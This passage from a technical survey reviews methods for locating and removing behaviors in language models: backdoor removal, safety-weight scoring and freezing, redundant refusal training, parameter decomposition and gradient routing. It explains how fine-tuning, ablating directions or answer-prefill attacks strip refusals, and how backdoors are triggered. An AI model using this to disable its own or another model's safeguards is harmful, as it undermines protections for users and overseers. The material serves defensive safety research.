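The fairest comparison for NEEDLE is with fine-tuning that also uses the trigger, inserting it into ordinary prompts and training the model to answer them normally. The table gives averages over two triggers, with NEEDLE first and fine-tuning second.

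| Model | Backdoor | Attack success rate, percent | Change in harmful answers, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Insult | 1.8 / 0.0 | +4.4 / −10.3 |
| | Refusal | 3.3 / 0.5 | +6.7 / +15.4 |
| | Code | 0.0 / 87.8 | +0.7 / +12.8 |
| Qwen | Insult | 1.5 / 0.5 | −12.3 / −8.3 |
| | Refusal | 13.5 / 0.5 | +2.1 / +18.2 |
| | Code | 0.0 / 87.8 | −1.1 / +0.4 |

Fine-tuning removed the insult and refusal backdoors more completely than NEEDLE did, so NEEDLE's lead in the overall average comes entirely from the code backdoor. For that backdoor, NEEDLE computed its direction from coding prompts, while the fine-tuning used general instructions. Fine-tuning on coding prompts with the trigger might have matched NEEDLE's result on this backdoor.

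NEEDLE's clearer advantage is that its edits changed the model's predictions on ordinary prompts far less than any of the fine-tuning methods did. NEEDLE also protects refusal when it removes b. For one insult backdoor in Gemma, removing b without this protection raised the rate of harmful answers by 14.0 points. Protecting a single refusal direction reduced the increase to 11.6 points, and the full method reduced it to 5.8.

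The refusal backdoor was the hardest for NEEDLE to remove, with an attack success rate of up to 15.5 percent remaining in Qwen. Kim and colleagues expected this, because the direction that carries this backdoor largely coincides with the direction of the refusals the method protects. After fine-tuning, only 0.5 percent of these attacks succeeded, but the models gave harmful answers much more often.

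## Refusals and other safety training

Developers who adapt a model to a new task want to keep what it learned in safety training, mainly to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning can weaken these refusals even when the new training data contain nothing harmful. Developers can use importance scores to choose which weights to protect, rather than which to change. If a score identifies the weights that refusals depend on, freezing those weights during fine-tuning should preserve the refusals.

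### Weights that refusals share with everything else

Wei and colleagues did the first study of this kind in 2024, on Llama-2-chat. They scored the weights on harmful requests paired with the model's own refusals. Removing the weights with the highest SNIP or Wanda scores ended the refusals, but average accuracy on six ordinary tests fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. Guessing would score about 0.375, since three of the tests have two answer choices per question and three have four.

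An attack counted as successful if the answer contained no typical refusal phrase, so a model that could no longer write a sentence counted as unsafe. Wei and colleagues suspect that damage to basic language ability contributed to the loss of refusals. These weights are necessary for refusing, but probably for most other tasks too. Filtering out the generally useful weights left a sparse set that was more specific to safety.

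They also found that a part of a model can carry information about safety without being responsible for refusals. A simple classifier could often tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the activations of a single attention head. Its accuracy was above 95 percent for more than half of the 1,024 heads, so high accuracy is a poor guide to which heads a refusal depends on.

### Freezing the highest-scoring weights

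Wei and colleagues then froze the top-scoring weights and fine-tuned the rest on ordinary instructions. With 67 percent of the weights frozen, fine-tuning on 100 examples still undid refusals in 89 percent of cases, compared with 94 percent when none were frozen. Freezing helped more with only 10 examples, lowering the rate from 53 to 23 percent. But the experiment had no control that froze an equal number of randomly chosen weights, so even this benefit may come from training fewer weights.

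Freezing the weights that score as important can fail to preserve refusals during fine-tuning, even when the scores are accurate for the current model. Suppose a harmful request gives each of two neurons an activation of 1. Their outgoing weights are u = 1 and v = 0, and the model refuses if u + v is above 0.5. Deleting u ends the refusals, so u is necessary. Deleting v changes nothing, and its magnitude, SNIP and Wanda scores are all zero. A developer who relies on these scores freezes u and leaves v trainable. If fine-tuning then moves v to −1, the sum is 0 and the refusals stop, although u hasn't changed.

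Even if certain weights are necessary for safe behavior in the current network, freezing them protects that behavior only if training can't build a route around them from the remaining weights. Wei and colleagues similarly suggest that their result occurs because fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original safety mechanism.

### Expected Safety Impact

In the example, the gradient alone would have shown that the sum is as sensitive to v as to u. SNIP loses this information because it multiplies the gradient by v's value, which is zero. Expected Safety Impact (ESI) multiplies the gradient by the typical spread of the weights instead, so v can score as high as u.

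Qi and colleagues, who introduced ESI in April 2026, compared it with other scores by adding random noise to the top 1 percent of weights by each score. The table gives attack success rates, in percent, on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

| Model | No noise | Random weights | Wanda | SNIP | ESI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 15.3 | 15.6 | 36.8 | 37.6 | 59.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 16.2 | 16.9 | 40.0 | 42.8 | 56.3 |
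| Mixtral 8x7B | 20.1 | 21.2 | 43.2 | 47.0 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3 30B | 3.2 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 9.8 | 24.2 |

All three scores beat random selection, but their rankings must differ a lot. In Llama 3 8B, adding noise to the top 0.1 percent of weights by ESI produced a larger increase in harmful answers than adding noise to ten times as many weights chosen by SNIP. The judge model counted only answers that fully carried out the harmful request, so broken text can't explain the increases. The test does suit ESI, though, because SNIP and Wanda estimate the effect of deleting weights, not of adding noise to them.

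ESI also helped to add safety. Qi and colleagues trained a Llama 3 8B model that had received no safety training to refuse harmful requests, changing only 1 percent of its weights. The attack success rate fell from 41.2 percent to 5.2 percent with weights chosen by ESI and to 32.7 percent with random ones, compared with 4.0 percent when all the weights were trained. The advantage over random selection was much larger than in the unlearning experiments with invented authors. However, Qi and colleagues used one learning rate for both selections, and random selection may have needed a higher one, as it did in those experiments.

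For the freezing test, they trained only the 10 percent of weights with the lowest ESI scores. After 1,000 steps on news classification, medical questions or school math, the attack success rate on HarmBench had risen by 0.1 to 1.1 points, compared with 8.8 to 11.4 points when they trained a random 10 percent. On WildJailbreak, whose harmful requests are disguised, the rate rose by 1.7 to 2.0 points with the lowest-scoring weights and 15.3 to 17.8 points with random ones. The paper's summary puts the loss of safety within 1 percent, which is roughly true of HarmBench but not of WildJailbreak.

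The models learned the new tasks about equally well with either selection, so the low-scoring weights could still affect what the models did. This is good evidence that the score can make ordinary fine-tuning safer.

### Why the two freezing tests disagree

The two freezing tests differ in almost every respect:

| | Wei and colleagues | Qi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Pruning score on refusals | ESI |
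| Models | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and 14B |
| Fine-tuning data | 10 to 100 varied instructions | 2,000 to 4,000 examples of one task |
| Weights frozen | Up to 67% | 90% |
| Random control | No | Yes |
| Attack succeeds if | The answer has no refusal phrase | A judge finds complete compliance |

The fine-tuning data may matter most. In Qi and colleagues' test, even models with a random 90 percent of their weights frozen lost only about 10 points of safety on HarmBench, whereas fine-tuning in the earlier test removed nearly all refusals. So ESI may have protected the models only against a mild threat. Qi and colleagues also did not include a run with no weights frozen, so we don't know how much the random freezing helped.

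To settle the conflict, researchers would need to test both scores on the same models and both kinds of data, freezing the same share of weights each time. They would also need to compare the results with those from freezing random weights and from full fine-tuning, using both measures of safety.

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, October 2026) shows how much the measure matters. The researchers worked with six models that had lost their refusals through harmful fine-tuning. They replaced the hidden state at one layer with the original model's hidden state and looked for the shallowest layer at which this restored refusals. They then froze every layer up to that depth and repeated the fine-tuning. As a control, they froze the same number of layers at the other end of the network.

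With enough harmful examples in the data, refusals fell to almost zero in all six models, whether or not the chosen layers were frozen. But a judge model rated the answers unsafe less often when those layers were frozen, and the control showed almost none of this improvement. The share of answers that were safe but contained no refusal phrase rose from 7 to 30 percent, and two thirds of these included a legal or ethical warning. Counting only refusal phrases would therefore miss the partial benefit of freezing that the judge's ratings showed.

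The same study provides the most direct evidence for routes built later. In Llama 3.1 8B, restoring the original hidden state first brought refusals back at about layer 15. When Lee and colleagues froze the first 18 of the 32 layers and repeated the fine-tuning, the fine-tuning still suppressed refusals by changing the remaining layers, and restoring the original hidden state brought refusals back only at layer 27 or 28.

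With freezing, the Llama model still refused 74 to 92 percent of harmful requests and learned its new task when 5 percent of the fine-tuning data was harmful. Freezing protected the model much less when the harmful share was larger, so it guards against customers' carelessness but not against determined attackers.

### Safety scores change during fine-tuning

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose a theory of why harmless fine-tuning can damage safety. They assume that refusals depend sharply on a few directions in weight space, those with the largest Fisher values. The first fine-tuning gradient may have no component along these directions, but the curvature of the fine-tuning loss can bend later steps toward them.

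Suppose weight a serves the new task and weight s affects safety. Both start at zero, and fine-tuning minimizes

−a + c·a·s

The gradient for s is c·a, which is zero at the start, so a check before training finds no conflict. After training for a short time t, a has grown to about t, and this has pushed s to about −ct²/2. If the loss on refusals rises by ½Fs², where F is the Fisher score of s, the damage is

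Fc²t⁴/8

Training for twice as long does sixteen times as much damage, which could make a gradual process look like a sudden collapse.

The theorem covers only the early part of training and assumes that the original model meets its safety goals perfectly. Springer and colleagues did not test the fourth-power growth in their experiments. In full fine-tuning, they found that the overlap between a model's weight changes and its safety-sensitive directions was larger for datasets that damaged safety more, with one exception. This pattern did not hold for LoRA.

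Freezing s would prevent the damage in this example, so the argument mainly applies to methods that inspect only the first gradient. But freezing fails if safety comes to depend on other weights. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that after harmless fine-tuning, the Fisher sensitivity of safety became concentrated in late MLP layers. Scores computed beforehand would therefore underrate some of the weights that now matter. *RefusalGuard* (2026) instead stabilizes the parts of the hidden states that control refusals and lets the weights adapt.

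### Making refusals redundant on purpose

Redundancy makes unwanted behaviors hard to remove, so a developer might use it to protect wanted ones. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, point out that several directions contribute to refusals in current models, but suppressing just one is often enough to stop them. The term "fail-closed" comes from safety engineering, where it describes a system that denies access when part of it breaks.

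Their training method repeats three steps, up to ten times:

1. Find a direction in the hidden states that controls refusals in the current model.
2. Remove this direction and all those found earlier from the hidden states whenever the model processes a harmful request.
3. Train the model to refuse anyway, while keeping its answers to harmless requests close to the original ones.

The third step forces the model to build another refusal mechanism, because the earlier ones are unavailable. The model learns in advance to work under damage, so it doesn't have to repair itself afterward.

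Across five models and six kinds of jailbreak, the average attack success rate fell from about 28 percent to 1.6 percent. The best of four other defenses reached 2.1 percent, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). However, that defense made the models refuse harmless requests more often.

A variant of the method confirms that a model can have several directions that affect refusals without having redundancy. The variant removes only the newest direction in each round, so the model can keep using the older ones. It also learned several directions that affect refusals, but when Coalson and Hong removed all ten directions from Llama 3 8B, the attack success rate rose to 97 percent, compared with only 1 percent for the full method.

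The protection is incomplete. A new search of the finished Llama 3 8B model found a direction whose removal still raised the attack success rate to 17 percent, compared with 93 percent for the original model. The finished model also remained highly vulnerable to attacks that write the beginning of its answer. Coalson and Hong did not test reasoning models, which may refuse in other ways.

They also applied Wei and colleagues' method for separating safety weights from generally useful ones. In three of the four original models, removing the selected weights could end most refusals while lowering ordinary accuracy by less than 8 percent. After the new training, a similar loss of refusals lowered accuracy by about 19 percent. More weights may have to be removed because of the extra copies, or refusals may now share more weights with general ability. Such sharing makes unlearning harder, but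 here it would help protect the model's refusals from removal.

Two other methods have similar aims. *NeuronGuard* (2026) identifies the neurons that currently matter most for safety, sets them to zero and trains the model to refuse without them. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) spreads refusals over more of the network after safety training and suggests that developers might instead do this during the main stage of preference training, when a model learns which answers people prefer.

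Coalson and Hong tested jailbreaks and the removal of directions and weights, but not further fine-tuning, which could bypass several copies at once. In the two-neuron example, adding a second copy of u raises the sum to 2, but fine-tuning can still cancel both copies by moving v to −2. Redundancy may also make freezing less reliable. Redundant copies can score near zero, so a developer who freezes only the top-scoring weights may leave all the copies free to change.

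## Alternatives: directions, learned components and training that confines a behavior

Scores for weights and neurons have two problems that a better formula can't fix. A behavior may not correspond to whole weights or neurons, and training has already stored it before anyone computes a score. Some researchers therefore score other units, such as directions in a weight matrix. Others change the training so that a behavior goes into weights they have chosen and can delete later.

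### Directions in a weight matrix

NEEDLE's edit against backdoors subtracts a rank-one matrix uvᵀ from a weight matrix, where u and v are vectors. Multiplying an input by uvᵀ gives u scaled by how much of v the input contains. Subtracting this matrix usually changes every weight a little, whereas pruning sets a few weights to zero.

The difficulty is choosing the direction. In *DV-Lens* (2026), Cui, Yu and colleagues choose it by its effect on the model's output. They measure how the output responds, on average, to small changes at a given layer, and from this compute the unit-length direction d that most favors the words for a concept. Each column w of the weight matrix has the score dᵀw, and the edit subtracts d(dᵀw) from the column. Across 21 models, edits of this kind changed the probabilities of the chosen words as predicted. The result concerns word probabilities, and a model that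 avoids the words may still have the knowledge behind them.

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AI Engram*, use the inputs to each layer instead. Let Σ⁺ be the sum of xxᵀ over the layer's inputs x on examples of the concept, and Σ⁻ the same sum over other examples. The part of W to subtract is

W⁺ = WΣ⁺(Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)⁻¹

with a pseudoinverse if the sum has no inverse. Take the layer with two neurons and two perpendicular features, u and v, and suppose each example activates only one feature. W⁺ is then exactly the part of W that reads u, so subtracting it has the same effect as projecting out u.

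With three equally strong features at 120 degrees to one another, the subtraction removes two thirds of the first feature's signal and one sixth of each of the others'. Projecting out the first feature completely would remove a quarter of each of the others'. The formula therefore does less damage to the other features but leaves a third of the first, and it can't avoid damage when there are too many features for all of them to be orthogonal. In an image classifier, Kwon and colleagues erased one of ten classes and left the other nine largely intact.

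### Directions with low curvature

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, start without examples of what they want to remove. For each MLP weight matrix they use an approximation called K-FAC:

1. Run the model on about 20 million tokens of ordinary text. Average aaᵀ over the inputs a to the matrix to get A, and ggᵀ over the gradients g at its output to get G.
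2. Find the eigenvectors v_j of A, with eigenvalues μ_j, and u_i of G, with eigenvalues λ_i.
3. Write W as the sum of the pieces C_ij u_i v_jᵀ, where C_ij = u_iᵀWv_j. The estimated curvature along each piece is λ_i μ_j.
4. Keep the pieces with the highest curvature until they account for a set share of the total, here 60 percent, and delete the rest.

The gradients use labels drawn from the model, so this approximates the true Fisher matrix. The approximation is diagonal in the new coordinates, so it contains no interactions between pieces of the same weight matrix, which Optimal Brain Damage would ignore. Optimal Brain Damage would score each piece by ½λ_i μ_j C_ij², while Merullo and colleagues leave out the factor C_ij², which reflects the size of the piece.

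Deleting the pieces with the lowest average curvature can remove memorized passages, even though the loss on each passage reacts very sharply to some changes in the weights. Each passage has its own sharp directions, so their curvature is low when averaged over all examples. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1 on every example, and another has a curvature of 100 on one memorized example in 10,000 and zero on the rest. Their averages are 1 and 0.01, so the method deletes the second direction first.

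The researchers edited three layers of OLMo-2 7B and tested whether the model still completed memorized passages word for word. They compared this edit with a learned mask over single weights, trained on other memorized passages, and with deleting the smallest pieces in a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into rank-one pieces without using any data.

| Method | Training passages recited, % | Historical quotations recited, % | Perplexity |
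|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.9 | 99.9 | 19.0 |
| Learned mask | 6.0 | 60.0 | 23.6 |
| Low curvature | 3.4 | 16.1 | 22.8 |
| Small singular values | 3.0 | 17.5 | 22.5 |

The mask worked on passages like those it was trained on but much less well on quotations. Curvature added little to the simpler decomposition here, though in a model with 1 billion weights it left fewer quotations memorized (27.7 against 39.6 percent). Both the curvature method and the simpler decomposition still needed some labels, because the researchers used memorized passages to choose which layers to edit.

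The edit also weakened other abilities that rely on rarely used directions. The model scored 95 to 106 percent of its original level on logical reasoning, but only 74 to 86 percent on recalling facts and 66 to 74 percent on math. In one word problem it reasoned exactly as before, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Recall of rare kinds of fact declined most, and accuracy on who runs a company fell by 78 percent.

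This method suits a developer who wants a model to recite less memorized text in general, but it cannot single out one phone number for removal. Merullo and colleagues do not claim to have fully removed any memory, and they expect memorized text to resurface after further training.

### Parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition learns the pieces instead of deriving them from a formula. It looks for pieces of which the model needs only a few on any given input. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied it to a whole language model. Their method works as follows:

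1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents plus a remainder, W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which leaves room for features in superposition.
2. Train a second network to predict, for every token, the causal importance g of each subcomponent. A value of 1 means that the model needs the subcomponent there, and 0 means that it can do without it.
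3. Multiply each subcomponent by a mask value between its g and 1, and run the model with these altered weights. Draw some masks at random, and find others by searching for the values that change the output most. The remainder always has an importance of 0, so the masks can remove it.
4. Train the subcomponents and the second network together to keep the output unchanged under all these masks. Add penalties for high importance, for importance on many tokens and for a large remainder.

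The search for harmful masks is the main difference from *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which used only random ones. Both methods require that the unimportant subcomponents can be removed in any combination, so two subcomponents that cancel each other out both count as important.

The model has four layers and 67 million weights, about 28 million of them outside the token embeddings. The decomposition covers its 24 attention and MLP matrices. Of the 38,912 subcomponents available, only 9,972 were used, and an average of 205 were important for each token. In further runs with between half and four times as many available, the number used stayed about the same, which suggests that the subcomponents reflect something in the model and not just the researchers' settings.

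Bushnaq and colleagues tested faithfulness by running the model on the subcomponents without the remainder. The last column of the table gives the share of total training compute the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Weights used | Loss | Equivalent training, % |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100 |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82 |
| Subcomponents under random masks | 2.84 | 27 |
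| Subcomponents multiplied by their importance | 2.99 | 9 |

Together, the subcomponents reproduce the model well, but keeping only the few marked as important on each token gives a much weaker model. The worst-case test searches for a harmful mask and measures how far the output probabilities move from the original ones by KL divergence, which is zero if they are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40.2 after 320, so some combinations of subcomponents marked as unimportant are essential.

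Bushnaq and colleagues would like more robustness but argue against requiring complete robustness, because a thorough search can combine tiny amounts of interference from many unused parts. They don't know how much robustness is enough. They also acknowledge that the model is small, that the network predicting importance is simple, and that they have no general measure of how simple a subcomponent is.

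The decomposition found units that a ranking of attention heads would miss. In the second layer, one pair of subcomponents makes several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing the pair's query subcomponent greatly reduced that attention, while removing most other query subcomponents hardly affected it.

### Removals built on a decomposition

In the paper, Bushnaq and colleagues test an edit but do not try to remove knowledge. They found several subcomponents that were active almost only at the start of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They changed the output vector of one so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o", and compared this with LoRA training to do the same. LoRA with 10 examples disturbed the surrounding text less than the manual edit but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, LoRA disturbed both less than the manual edit. The researchers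 say that they picked an easy case.

Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, tested removals. They decompose only what the model uses on chosen inputs and leave everything else in the remainder. In a 12-layer model about the size of GPT-2 small, they targeted two lines of Python code, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd", and found 248 subcomponents. Ablating those specific to one line stopped the model from completing it, and the KL divergence on other text stayed below 0.01. When they ran the decomposition on the two lines alone, without ordinary text, ablating any of the subcomponents they found had heavy side effects.

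CSS, a language that describes the layout of web pages, was a broader and harder target. They found 1,638 subcomponents for it in the four-layer model but could not delete them all, because many are also active on other text. Removing single subcomponents specific to CSS made the model worse at CSS without changing its performance on other languages, but this fell far short of removing the whole ability.

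Redundancy is also a problem here, because the penalty on importance favors keeping only one of several copies. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a small model in which either of two attention layers could copy a number, and the decomposition missed many of the subcomponents involved. They found preliminary signs of the same problem for CSS but not for the two lines of Python. They did not test relearning or compare their removals with standard unlearning methods. They expect facts about the world to be harder to remove than short memorized sequences.

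### Gradient routing

If researchers decide before training where a behavior will go, they don't have to find it afterward. LACUNA's masks do this to create an answer key for tests, but the same idea can serve removal. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, call their version Expand, Route, Ablate:

1. Add extra neurons to some layers of an untrained model.
2. Train the model on everything. On chosen tokens from the forget set, let the gradient pass through the extra neurons and block it, or even reverse it, at the original neurons of those layers. The forward pass stays normal.
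3. Delete the extra neurons, then train briefly on the retained data to repair the damage.

One experiment used a model with 28 million weights, trained on children's stories. A fifth of the stories mentioned forests, trees or woodland, and these made up the forget set. When some of them had no label, routing removed more than data filtering, which means training a new model without the labeled stories. Routing kept this advantage after retraining on 64 of the forest stories. When all the forest stories were labeled, filtering resisted retraining best. Routing also made the model worse on the other stories, especially when routing covered more data.

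In a larger test on a model with 0.7 billion weights, they routed only 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "DNA". Deleting the chosen neurons at first raised the loss more on ordinary text (by 1.94) than on text about dangerous biology (by 1.69). After a short round of repair training on ordinary text and retraining on two biology examples, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology, but only 0.03 above it on ordinary text. Leaving the 20 tokens out of the measurement barely changed the result, so the removal extended beyond those tokens.

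### Selective Gradient Masking

The graded-separation experiment on biology used Selective Gradient Masking, which Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed from gradient routing. They reserve a few attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer for the topic to be removed. Training then depends on the label:

| Training text | Forward pass | Gradients | Weights that change |
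|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled as the topic | Normal | Set to zero for all but the reserved weights | Reserved |
| Labeled as other text | Reserved weights set to zero | Normal | All others |
| Unlabeled | Normal | Normal | All |

The method sets the reserved weights to zero after training. Masking the gradients helps make the removal complete, because labeled text on the topic can't change any other weights. Zeroing the reserved weights in the forward pass while training on other text helps make the removal specific, because the model has to learn that text without them.

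The older method blocks the gradient at the neurons' activations. This also changes the gradients that reach earlier layers, and training on the topic can still alter the matrices that produce a layer's output. Selective Gradient Masking computes every gradient normally and then discards some of them.

Unlabeled text on the topic can change any weight, but most of what the model learns from it ends up in the reserved weights. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. Labeled examples first build useful features in the reserved weights. These features also help predict unlabeled text on the same topic, so the remaining error is smaller and changes the other weights less.

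Suppose the model's output on a Spanish word is f + r, where f comes from the reserved weights and r from the rest, and the target is 1. If both start at zero and train equally fast, each reaches 0.5, and deleting f leaves half the target output. If training on labeled text has already raised f to 0.9, training on unlabeled text adds only the remaining 0.1, split equally between f and r, so r ends at 0.05.

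If this explanation is right, absorption should fail when the reserved weights play no part in processing unlabeled text. Cloud and colleagues tried such a design, with separate MLPs for the forget set and for everything else, and the removal failed unless every forest story had a label. Shilov and colleagues also measured gradients in a model trained on English and Spanish stories. Without masking, Spanish text changed the reserved weights much more than English text did. The two languages changed the other weights by similar amounts, so the size of the gradients doesn't fully explain why so little Spanish ended up in those weights.

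### Removing biology, and what it cost

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, reserving one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer for biology. They compared it with two models trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed articles classified as biology, and the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much compute an ordinary model would need to reach each loss, as a percentage of a full training run.

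| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Gradient Masking | 1 | 62 | 95 |
| Weak filter | 5 | 93 | 110 |
| Strict filter | 4 | 33 | 115 |

Masking removed the most biology and reduced performance on general topics by the equivalent of about 5 percent of the compute. The filtered models scored above 100 on those topics because the time saved was used to train them on more general text. On related subjects, masking did far better than the strict filter but considerably worse than the weak one. Part of the gap with the weak filter may come from biology passages in articles with other labels. The weak filter keeps those passages, while masking tends to move what the model learns from them into the reserved weights.

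Part of the removal came from the training restrictions, which had largely kept the model from learning biology. Before the deletion, it knew only as much biology as an ordinary model would after 15 percent of the training. With looser masking and more reserved neurons, the figure was 70 percent before the deletion and 12 percent after it. A developer who wants a full version for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else therefore has to accept a less thorough removal.

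Wrong labels harm filtering more than they harm training that confines a behavior. In the bilingual model, with 64 million weights, a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) had no label. After the deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary one trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7 percent of the unlabeled amount. This leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million weights, though all of these are tiny. With filtering, the model learns from all the text the filter misses. If all the Spanish text is labeled, filtering removes the ability about as well and takes less compute.

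To test relearning, Shilov and colleagues trained the Wikipedia models on an equal mixture of biology and other text until their loss on biology matched that of an unfiltered model:

| Method | Training steps | Biology tokens, millions |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied after ordinary training | 50 | 13 |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 350 | 92 |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 |

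The masked model took seven times as long to relearn biology as the RMU model, and about as long as a model trained with the weak filter, which removed biology articles. Part of its small lead over the weak-filter model came from being slightly worse overall. It took about as many steps as a weak-filter model stopped early at the same level of general knowledge. The masked model recovered faster at the beginning, which suggests that some of its biology knowledge had been only superficially removed.

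These tests measure loss rather than what someone could do with the model. The topic also made up almost 4 percent of the text, probably more than a dangerous subject would in practice. Later work has tried the idea at larger scale and with more topics. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) gives each restricted topic its own small MLPs, and one training run approximates five separately filtered models. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) freezes finished models of up to 32 billion weights and routes unwanted behavior into removable add-on weights during fine-tuning.

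### What each method needs

| Method | Requirements | Problem it addresses | Problems that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting a direction | Finished model, examples of the behavior and of others | Features spread over several neurons | Extra copies, overlapping features |
| Deleting low-curvature pieces | Finished model, ordinary text | Memorized text that nobody has listed | No choice of target, damage to math and rare facts |
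| Parameter decomposition | Finished model, text, a long optimization | Mechanisms that cut across neurons and heads | Redundant copies, untested on large models |
| Selective Gradient Masking | Control of training, labels for part of the topic | Unknown location, missed labels | Damage to related subjects, a target fixed in advance |
| Data filtering | Control of training, labels for nearly all of the topic | Storage of the topic in the first place | Text that the filter misses |

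In the tests where unlearning at the true location gave no advantage, that location also held knowledge the model was supposed to keep. Weights that training reserves for a behavior hold little else, so a developer can delete them outright without needing an update rule that balances forgetting against damage to other knowledge.

Training that confines a behavior requires the developer to choose the target in advance. That is possible for a subject such as virology, but not for a phone number whose owner complains a year later, or for a backdoor in a model that someone else trained. In those cases only the methods for finished models apply, and none of the tests of these methods described here measured relearning. Even after perfect removal, anyone who has the weights can teach the model the subject again by training it on new text, and Shilov and colleagues expect that a user could also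 supply the missing knowledge in the prompt.
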